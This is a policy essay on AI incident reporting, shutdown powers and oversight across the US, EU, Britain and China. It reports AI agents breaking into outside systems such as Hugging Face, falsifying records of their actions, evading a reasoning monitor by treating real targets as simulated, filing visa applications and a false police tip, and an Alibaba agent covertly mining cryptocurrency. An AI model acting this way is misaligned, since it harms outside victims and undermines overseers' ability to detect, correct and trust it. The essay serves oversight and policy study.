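OpenAI has become more willing to stop its own work. On 7 July it restarted its hacking tests, two days after opening an investigation into its agents' behaviour. But on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards models for completing tasks. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it did not resume until 1 October. However, this second pause was necessary only because a research model had reached the internet again, with limited access, two months after the Hugging Face attack.

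OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. A central system can stop the output of any model on a job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In July, by comparison, the last model involved in the attack was still running nine days after OpenAI recognised what its agents had done.

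The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI's other targets allow 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff and another 30 for them to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt most of Anthropic's intrusions, in which Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours. It might have been too slow for the Medicare portal, which the agent entered between about 4 and 5 a.m.

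Both estimates assume that a monitor raises an alert, which is the least certain step. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its past intrusions, the monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious package case because Claude's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

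## Who must be told and who can order a stop in the United States and Europe

California and the European Union (EU) already had laws on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said their law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. OpenAI did report it to the EU, though it is unclear whether it had to. Officials in neither place clearly had the power to stop the tests.

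### The rules in force by December 2026

No American federal law clearly requires a developer to report a break-out, as Fischer and Presta point out, so the legal duties come from the states. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define such incidents in essentially the same way but allow only 72 hours to report them.

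*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, but they must disclose evidence that government bodies can check. Lawmakers can use this evidence to write better rules. The public will see little of it, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and the emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

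The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

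The federal government acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications and sent a false police tip. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting such incidents. The next day, the federal agencies NIST (which sets technical standards), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian networks) published voluntary guidelines, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

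| Regime | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if lives are at risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in early 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in early 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
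| EU, AI Act | In force | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demand without a clear legal duty | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | – | The three agencies |

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord deals more with audits than with incident reports. It commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta.

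### The Hugging Face intrusion under California's law

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the level for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
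- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The intrusion injured nobody, and neither company reported damage near that scale, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and METR later found that some had falsified records of their actions. But OpenAI could argue that these falsifications were small trials and did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta add that no break-out so far has clearly met it.

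A broader definition of what must be reported would have helped more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack and announced this the next day, well within every limit in the table. But its on-call staff had found agents using an unauthorised message board on 27 June. If the law had covered that discovery, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion, and California's 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, the day after it. A report would not have stopped the test by itself, but somebody would have had to work out what the agents were doing to write it.

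### What the EU has asked OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act defines a serious incident by actual harm, in much the same terms as the OECD, so it arguably does not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. It also reported a separate case from May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

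In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. The office also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

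The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December, although several news outlets described this as one. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

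Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' break-ins happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This argument matters because a law that covered only released models would miss tests, in which a model can be more dangerous than after its release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the company ran its hacking tests without the safeguards it adds to released models.

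The EU has also been slow to respond. Its first formal requests came about 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, far too late to help contain the attack, though they may help the EU make companies change their practices.

### Control incidents and near misses

The American guidelines define an incident by what the model did, so an incident doesn't require harm. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. This counts as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

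A cybersecurity incident is an event that threatens information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. Anthropic's visa applications look like a control incident, but they involved no conventional break-in. If a criminal tricks a model into stealing data, the theft is a cybersecurity incident, but the guidelines do not treat it as primarily a control incident, because the model was following somebody's instructions.

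The distinction affects what a company fixes. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. This is true of the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. But Anthropic later found that its own models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and closing the connection does not change that tendency. A company that classed such an event only as a security failure might repair the network and keep training the model in the same way, much as OpenAI repaired a server on 5 July and restarted its tests.

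The guidelines also cover near misses, events that did not become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might discover that its supposedly closed test environment is connected to the internet, and report this to staff instead of using the connection. This is a near miss because another agent in the same environment might use it.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than break-ins. Suppose one in 30 such discoveries leads to a break-in, and each of ten companies makes three discoveries a year. An office that receives only reports of break-ins will see about one case a year, while an office that also receives reports of near misses will see about 30. If 20 of those involve the same supplier, officials can warn its other customers before anyone suffers harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose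 AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents and notes that reports can reveal new risks and help officials evaluate safety measures.

The disadvantage is that an office without enough specialists could overlook a serious report among thousands of minor ones. Many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Officials therefore need a way to rank reports by severity, which the federal guidelines leave for future work.

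Even this broad definition leaves out some failures. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses, in its work on chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Such a gap would not count as a control near miss because the main danger is that people will misuse the model, but officials would have good reason to want to know about it.

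GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, and for rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, with follow-up checks and a way to share the lessons across the industry. GovAI also recommends making it easier to trace an agent to its operator. This would have helped Hugging Face, which expelled the agents without knowing whose they were.

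### One recipient or several

A single national office would have the best chance of noticing that incidents at different companies share a cause, such as Irregular's faulty test set-up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports a federal hub that would collect voluntary reports and, where needed, set standards based on them. One office would also give companies a single address to write to, whereas OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to a public inbox.

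If the office that is told about an incident could also order a stop, it would not have to persuade another agency first. Responsibilities in the United States are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work.

But a single office can also misjudge a report or bury it, as local health authorities in Wuhan did with early cases. The Hugging Face intrusion is a milder example. If California had been the only recipient, the case could have ended when it found that the threshold was not met. The EU had its own definition and officials, who asked for more.

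Reporting an incident to several recipients helps only if they are independent of one another. The federal guidelines name three agencies, but all belong to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to hide an incident could pressure all three. A state government or the AI Office would be harder for a president to silence. With too many recipients, though, each may assume that another is handling the incident, and engineers may spend the first days filling in forms instead of containing the model.

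Governments could get most of both benefits by agreeing on one form that a developer sends to several offices at the same time. One office could look for patterns and coordinate the response, while the others kept their own copies and could object if it did nothing. Some details, such as an unrepaired software flaw, should go to fewer people at first.

The victim of an incident may not hear about it even if the government does. California's emergency office, for example, might not know which Australian official to call. The federal guidelines treat telling affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three separate practices. They also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, which Hugging Face could have used if it had suspected OpenAI.

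### Candid reports and lawsuits

Because a candid report can help someone sue the company, a lawyer might advise staff to write as little as possible.

Companies face a real but limited legal risk. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face, as well as Alabama's subpoena. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, which Fischer and Presta argue is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. A victim might still sue a developer for negligence, and an ignored internal warning would be strong evidence.

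GovAI proposes trial "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and honest reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy research organisation IAPS, makes a similar proposal. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

Aviation has used this approach since the 1970s. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names. If the mistake was not deliberate, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, and one of its design questions is whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency. Removing names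 will often fail to hide an AI developer's identity, because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with thousands of pilots.

A safe harbour also has a drawback for victims. If it covered everything in a report, a company could protect damaging evidence by reporting it. A narrower version would stop courts from using the report itself against the company, but would leave the original logs and messages available as evidence. It would cover only reports that arrived on time, and companies that had concealed something would lose the protection. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent, because an opposing lawyer could use a report to work out which logs to ask for.

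### What an outside reviewer can see

If a company gives outside reviewers enough access, they can check whether its reports are accurate and complete. METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how the terms of a review affect what the reviewer can find and publish.

In an August report on the risks from its models between February and July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling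 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. This was enough for them to find weak arguments, and it included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they had no wider access to the company's records, so they could not have found an incident that the report left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

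METR later got much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

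Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR on evidence they cannot see. METR has some claim to that trust because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, writing in May that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). A government reviewer with a legal right to the full evidence could check such judgements without publishing trade secrets.

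Giving a reviewer access can also lead a company to find problems itself. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while collecting records for METR. Audits under the White House Accord could have the same effect, but unless their terms guarantee access and the right to publish, a company could give its auditor as little as METR had for the first review.

### Who can order a stop

California's law does not let officials shut down a model. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only afterward. The laws in New York and Illinois follow California's approach, which relies on disclosure.

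The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. This could protect European customers from a dangerous product. The power would have been of little use on 11 July, even if it had already been in force, because the attack came from an internal test by an American company.

The voluntary federal guidelines leave developers to decide whether to order a stop. They advise companies to decide in advance how to respond to particular events, and to build tools that can quickly block or end an agent's activity. CyberScoop reports that the guidelines also call for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their involvement is sensible for restarts, since OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July before its leaders understood the earlier warnings, but it could delay a pause. OpenAI's new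 default, under which staff on duty pause first, is better suited to an attack that spreads in hours.

Two bills in Congress would give the government a larger role. The first, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call (2026). It would generally cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, says that defying a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times what the smallest company covered earns from those systems each day. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue, so the company could lose less money by defying an order than by obeying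 it.

The bill would also require companies to keep the technical means to shut a model down, which may matter more than the fine. OpenAI found a model still running days after staff had reported shutting down the whole family. But the department could order a stop only if it knew about the danger. In July, the public did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until eight days after Hugging Face had expelled the agents. So a shutdown power needs a reporting rule that covers early warnings. One of the sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting the month before.

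The other bill, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have licensed private verifiers monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill. Requiring a court order gives the developer a chance to respond and makes political misuse harder. The process suits a planned release better than an attack in progress, when even a day's delay could be too long.

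Britain has no law requiring AI incidents to be reported and no power to stop a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both among ten gaps in the country's rules, along with weak protection for whistleblowers and inadequate redress for victims. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator, so it cannot compel a company to disclose an incident or act on a warning.

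The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. But it acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British order could keep a dangerous model from customers in Britain but could not stop a test abroad.

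## How China would handle an AI emergency

The Chinese leadership can already order a company to stop a project, a power that American lawmakers are still debating. The Communist Party has authority over the regulators and the courts, so no company can lawfully resist it for long. But AI development in China is less centralized than political power. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance independently build competing models, and their own engineers would usually be the first to see an agent break out. How well China handled an incident would depend on how quickly the leadership learned of it from those companies.

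### The emergency system

After SARS, China built a national emergency system known as "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" refers to the emergency plans that governments prepare at every level, and the "systems" are the institutions in charge, their working procedures and the laws that bind them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as a way to settle responsibilities in advance and mobilise resources quickly.

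The main law, the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), places the response to any emergency under the Communist Party's leadership. It grades natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents at four levels, from common to especially serious, and divides the response into four phases. Zhang and colleagues suggest how each phase could apply to AI.

| Phase | Aim | Suggested steps for AI |
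|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and plan for them | Developers commit in advance to safeguards for each level of dangerous ability |
| Monitoring and early warning | Notice an emergency early | Developers test models regularly, and data centres watch for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Contain the harm | Developers suspend the model, and data centres cut off its computing power |
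| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Developers investigate without seeking to punish, then rehearse for the next case |

These are proposals, but the government has started to add AI to the system. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need widespread monitoring. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

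China has not publicly settled who would take charge in an AI emergency. According to Gong (2025), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, the national emergency plan covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. A runaway model could count as either an accident or a public security event, which different ministries handle. Officials might lose hours deciding who is in charge unless they settle it beforehand.

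The binding rules mostly cover products for the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Officials can therefore block a release, but most of the American break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing models internally. Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules focus more on harmful content and ordinary security failures than on catastrophes. A broader AI law is in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

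### Deadlines of one hour and four hours

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set far shorter deadlines than California's 15 days or the EU code's five. Operators report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, or to the department that supervises their industry. *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (Mayer Brown, 2025) and *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (DLA Piper, 2025) describe the reporting steps.

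| Who has the incident | First report due | First recipient | National authorities told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Supervising department and police | Within another 30 minutes |
| Central government body | 2 hours | – | – |
| Any other network operator | 4 hours | Provincial office of the CAC | Within another hour |

Operators must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels, but the last column applies only to the top two. An AI company that recognised a major incident at 9 a.m. would have to tell the province by 1 p.m., and the province would have to tell Beijing by 2 p.m. The company must file a second report once the incident is over, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. All these reports go to officials, and none of these deadlines is for telling the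 public.

The deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of an incident, so they speed up reporting but not detection. Anthropic, Google and Meta took months to learn that their models had entered other organisations' systems, and a four-hour deadline would not have helped them find out sooner. A break-out that did little damage would also probably fall below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face intrusion fell below California's.

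Reporting through the province carries a risk seen in Wuhan, where local health authorities stood between doctors and the national disease reporting system. A provincial office could grade an incident one level too low, perhaps to protect a large local employer, and would then have no duty to pass it on within the hour. It would be harder for the office to hold back reports from operators of critical infrastructure, because they report to two bodies.

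### An Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-documented Chinese case so far comes from Alibaba's own researchers. Their technical paper *Let It Flow*, first released at the end of December 2025, describes how they built an AI agent called ROME. It reports that during training the agent opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, of a kind that can bypass a firewall, and diverted processors from its training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

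Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers. The researchers first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular times across different training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code and using tools.

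OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 5 July 2026, when they repaired a server without asking why agents had attacked it. At both companies, people trained to look for intruders saw the symptoms first and had to work out that the intruder was their own model. Alibaba's researchers succeeded because they could compare two separate records. One of these, the firewall's log, was outside the agent's training environment, though it belonged to the same group of companies.

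The paper gives no date for the first alert, so the four lags cannot be calculated. The passage about the incident was a small part of a long paper about building agents, so most people who follow AI heard of it only in March 2026, more than two months after the paper's release, when readers had drawn attention to it online. A regulator who relied on company announcements would have missed the incident.

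Still, the researchers published an embarrassing failure that outsiders were unlikely to discover, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers always hide such events. But the case was fairly safe to publish, since the known harm was some wasted computing power at Alibaba. It provides little evidence of what a company would do if its agent had broken into a ministry's computer systems.

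### Why so few Chinese cases are public

Chinese officials did speak openly about another agent, OpenClaw, an open-source program that can operate a user's computer and accounts. It spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, and central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Zhang and colleagues recount that the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or business data. A state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and shut down anything dangerous.

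The response was quick and public, but it was also easy to make. Anyone could download OpenClaw and see the problem, and no Chinese official's reputation depended on the software. The response is therefore better evidence of how China handles a widely known danger than of whether Beijing would learn of a hidden one.

Apart from the Alibaba case, China has no widely known counterpart to the break-ins that American developers disclosed in 2026. The number of public cases depends on three quantities, of which outsiders know none:

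public incidents = all incidents × share found × share disclosed

China's public record of AI incidents could look the same whether the country was unusually safe or unusually secretive. If Chinese developers had 40 incidents, found half of them and disclosed one in 20 of those, the public would know of one. The public would also know of one if developers had only two incidents, found one and disclosed it.

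A short list of known incidents can be misleading. In the American case, most of the break-ins now known came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led other developers to search their records. No disclosure by a Chinese developer has prompted a comparable search by its rivals.

Other signs also suggest that Chinese developers publish little about dangerous behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack or copy themselves, but has not released the results. Such weak disclosure makes a lack of incident reports poor evidence that no incidents have occurred, though it does not prove that companies hide them.

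The short list is more informative about harm abroad. If a Chinese agent had attacked a company as watchful as Hugging Face, the company could have announced it without Beijing's permission, just as scientists in Bangkok found the coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so researchers anywhere can test how the models behave. But those researchers cannot see what happened during training, which is when Alibaba's agent went wrong.

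### Could China stop a dangerous project faster?

In online debates about AI in 2025, some people argued that the Chinese state could halt a dangerous AI project more easily than the American government could. An American president who wanted to stop a company would need a legal basis, and the company could go to court, lobby Congress and appeal to the public. A Chinese company has none of these defences. If China's leaders decided that a model was dangerous, they could close the project and order cloud companies and network operators to cut off the model, all on the same day.

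The state has shown that it can halt a powerful company's plans at short notice. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that China has also regulated AI quickly, through targeted responses to concrete problems, without waiting for one overarching law.

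The advantage matters if a developer refuses to stop. It matters less if the developer cooperates, as OpenAI did in July once its leaders understood what their agents had done. Even then, OpenAI had trouble finding every model that was still running, and a government order would not have solved that problem.

The leadership also can't order a stop until it knows about the danger. Ant's dispute with financial regulators was already public, because its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech days before they acted. In Wuhan, by contrast, most of the delay came before the national leadership told the provinces to prepare, and very little came from carrying out the lockdown. If an AI emergency followed the same course, the response would be fast only after the leadership had decided to act.

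Local officials would again have reasons to delay, because a successful AI company brings a city jobs, taxes and prestige. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the tension between the Chinese government's roles as investor, customer and regulator of AI. If an engineer posted a warning online, censors might delete it or the police might treat it as a rumour, as they did Li Wenliang's. Engineers who were never threatened might also stay silent because they remembered his case.

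Defenders of the argument can answer that AI is easier to monitor than disease. China has thousands of hospitals but only a few dozen companies and data centres able to train the most capable models. Beijing could collect records from them directly rather than through provincial offices, which would remove much of the problem of local concealment. But the disease reporting system was also supposed to bypass local officials, and it failed because hospitals still answered to them. Direct monitoring of AI would work only if companies did not have to please local officials.

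China's leaders could halt an AI project in a day, but that power would not help if they wanted the project to continue. They might think a model that offered a military or economic lead was worth the risk, and no court, newspaper or opposition party could force them to explain themselves. They could keep the project running against all advice. They kept zero-COVID in place for months after it had become far more damaging, even though everyone could see the lockdowns.

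China would probably contain a danger sooner than the United States if its leadership recognised the danger and had no stake in it. The record gives little reason to be confident that China would also order containment sooner if the danger began inside a favoured company.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Other countries may need a warning before the American or Chinese government has stopped a model. On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out the disputed American controls on chip exports. By 24 September, the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

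China and the United States announced on 26 September that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use nearly the same words but do not define an incident. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

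A week after the announcement, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). On 8 October a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, asked when the dialogue would meet, referred reporters to the responsible department. Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

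Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?* that China and the US must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It said they must then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report. The last point is the hardest, because neither country has an obvious way to punish the other for not reporting.

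After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described limits how armies use AI but leaves open the questions about incident reports.

The channel could shorten only the time between one government learning of an incident and telling the other. Under China's reporting rules, Beijing may well learn of a serious Chinese incident within hours. Washington has no equally clear right to hear from American developers, so it might have nothing to pass on. To use the channel, each government would also have to admit a failure to its main rival, and perhaps reveal what its best models can do. In January 2020, Chinese officials briefed the WHO about the outbreak in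 Wuhan only after it had asked.

An emergency phone line between the two governments is useful only if both answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular exchanges about minor incidents, such as the one at Alibaba, would build that habit and require little of either side. Direct contact between developers and security teams in the two countries would also let a warning get through if officials held it back.

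## What carries over from a pandemic to an AI model

In Wuhan, the people who got the news out mostly acted without official permission. Across countries, governments that faced more checks also published more accurate death counts. One could infer that AI incidents will also go better if many independent bodies can notice, speak and act, but that inference rests on six premises.

| | Premise | Does it hold for AI? |
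|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders can see the danger | In part |
| 2 | An independent record can expose a false account | Not yet |
| 3 | Someone can end the danger once people recognise it | In part: yes for a hosted model, no for copies that others hold |
| 4 | There is time to deliberate | In part: rarely in the first hours, usually afterwards |
| 5 | Subordinates have reasons to withhold bad news | Yes |
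| 6 | A country's form of government predicts how an incident will go | No, for most incidents so far |

Writers on AI policy disagree about the comparison. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* recommends learning from pandemic preparedness, because the American government has practised identifying unfamiliar biological threats quickly. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects that a pathogen can attack only bodies, while AI can also harm computers, infrastructure and political systems. It adds that AI has no reporting rules and no office to receive reports, but California and the EU now have both. Its point about targets still holds, because nobody knows which computer a misbehaving model will enter next, while doctors know to look for a new disease in their patients.

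### Who can see the danger

Many people can see an outbreak because it fills hospitals. Doctors at several Wuhan hospitals, a private laboratory in Guangzhou and scientists in Bangkok all found evidence of the new virus. But a model's misconduct may appear only in one company's logs until the model reaches an outsider. OpenAI's agents were breaking its rules for more than six weeks before Hugging Face could have noticed anything.

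Many observers can be more likely to notice a problem than a few experts. If each of 200 doctors has a 2% chance of recognising a new disease, the chance that at least one does is 98%. If each of five engineers has a 20% chance of spotting a break-out, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Both figures assume that people judge independently, but engineers who rely on the same monitoring software probably don't.

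*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detecting such incidents depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Openly released models are even harder to monitor because people can run and modify them unobserved.

Computers keep records, so a developer that looks back can see more of an AI incident than investigators can see of an outbreak. Anthropic could search old test logs and find intrusions that had happened months earlier, whereas an infection that nobody tested for usually leaves no such trace. Outsiders, however, see less of an AI incident than of an outbreak.

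### Checking the official account

Comparing all registered deaths with the number normally expected exposed false COVID-19 figures. The same check is not possible for AI incidents, because they have no complete register and no expected number. They are also too few for the statistical tests that researchers used to find manipulated daily COVID-19 figures.

Public databases of AI incidents, which draw mainly on news reports, are a poor substitute. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes three things:

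recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harm reported

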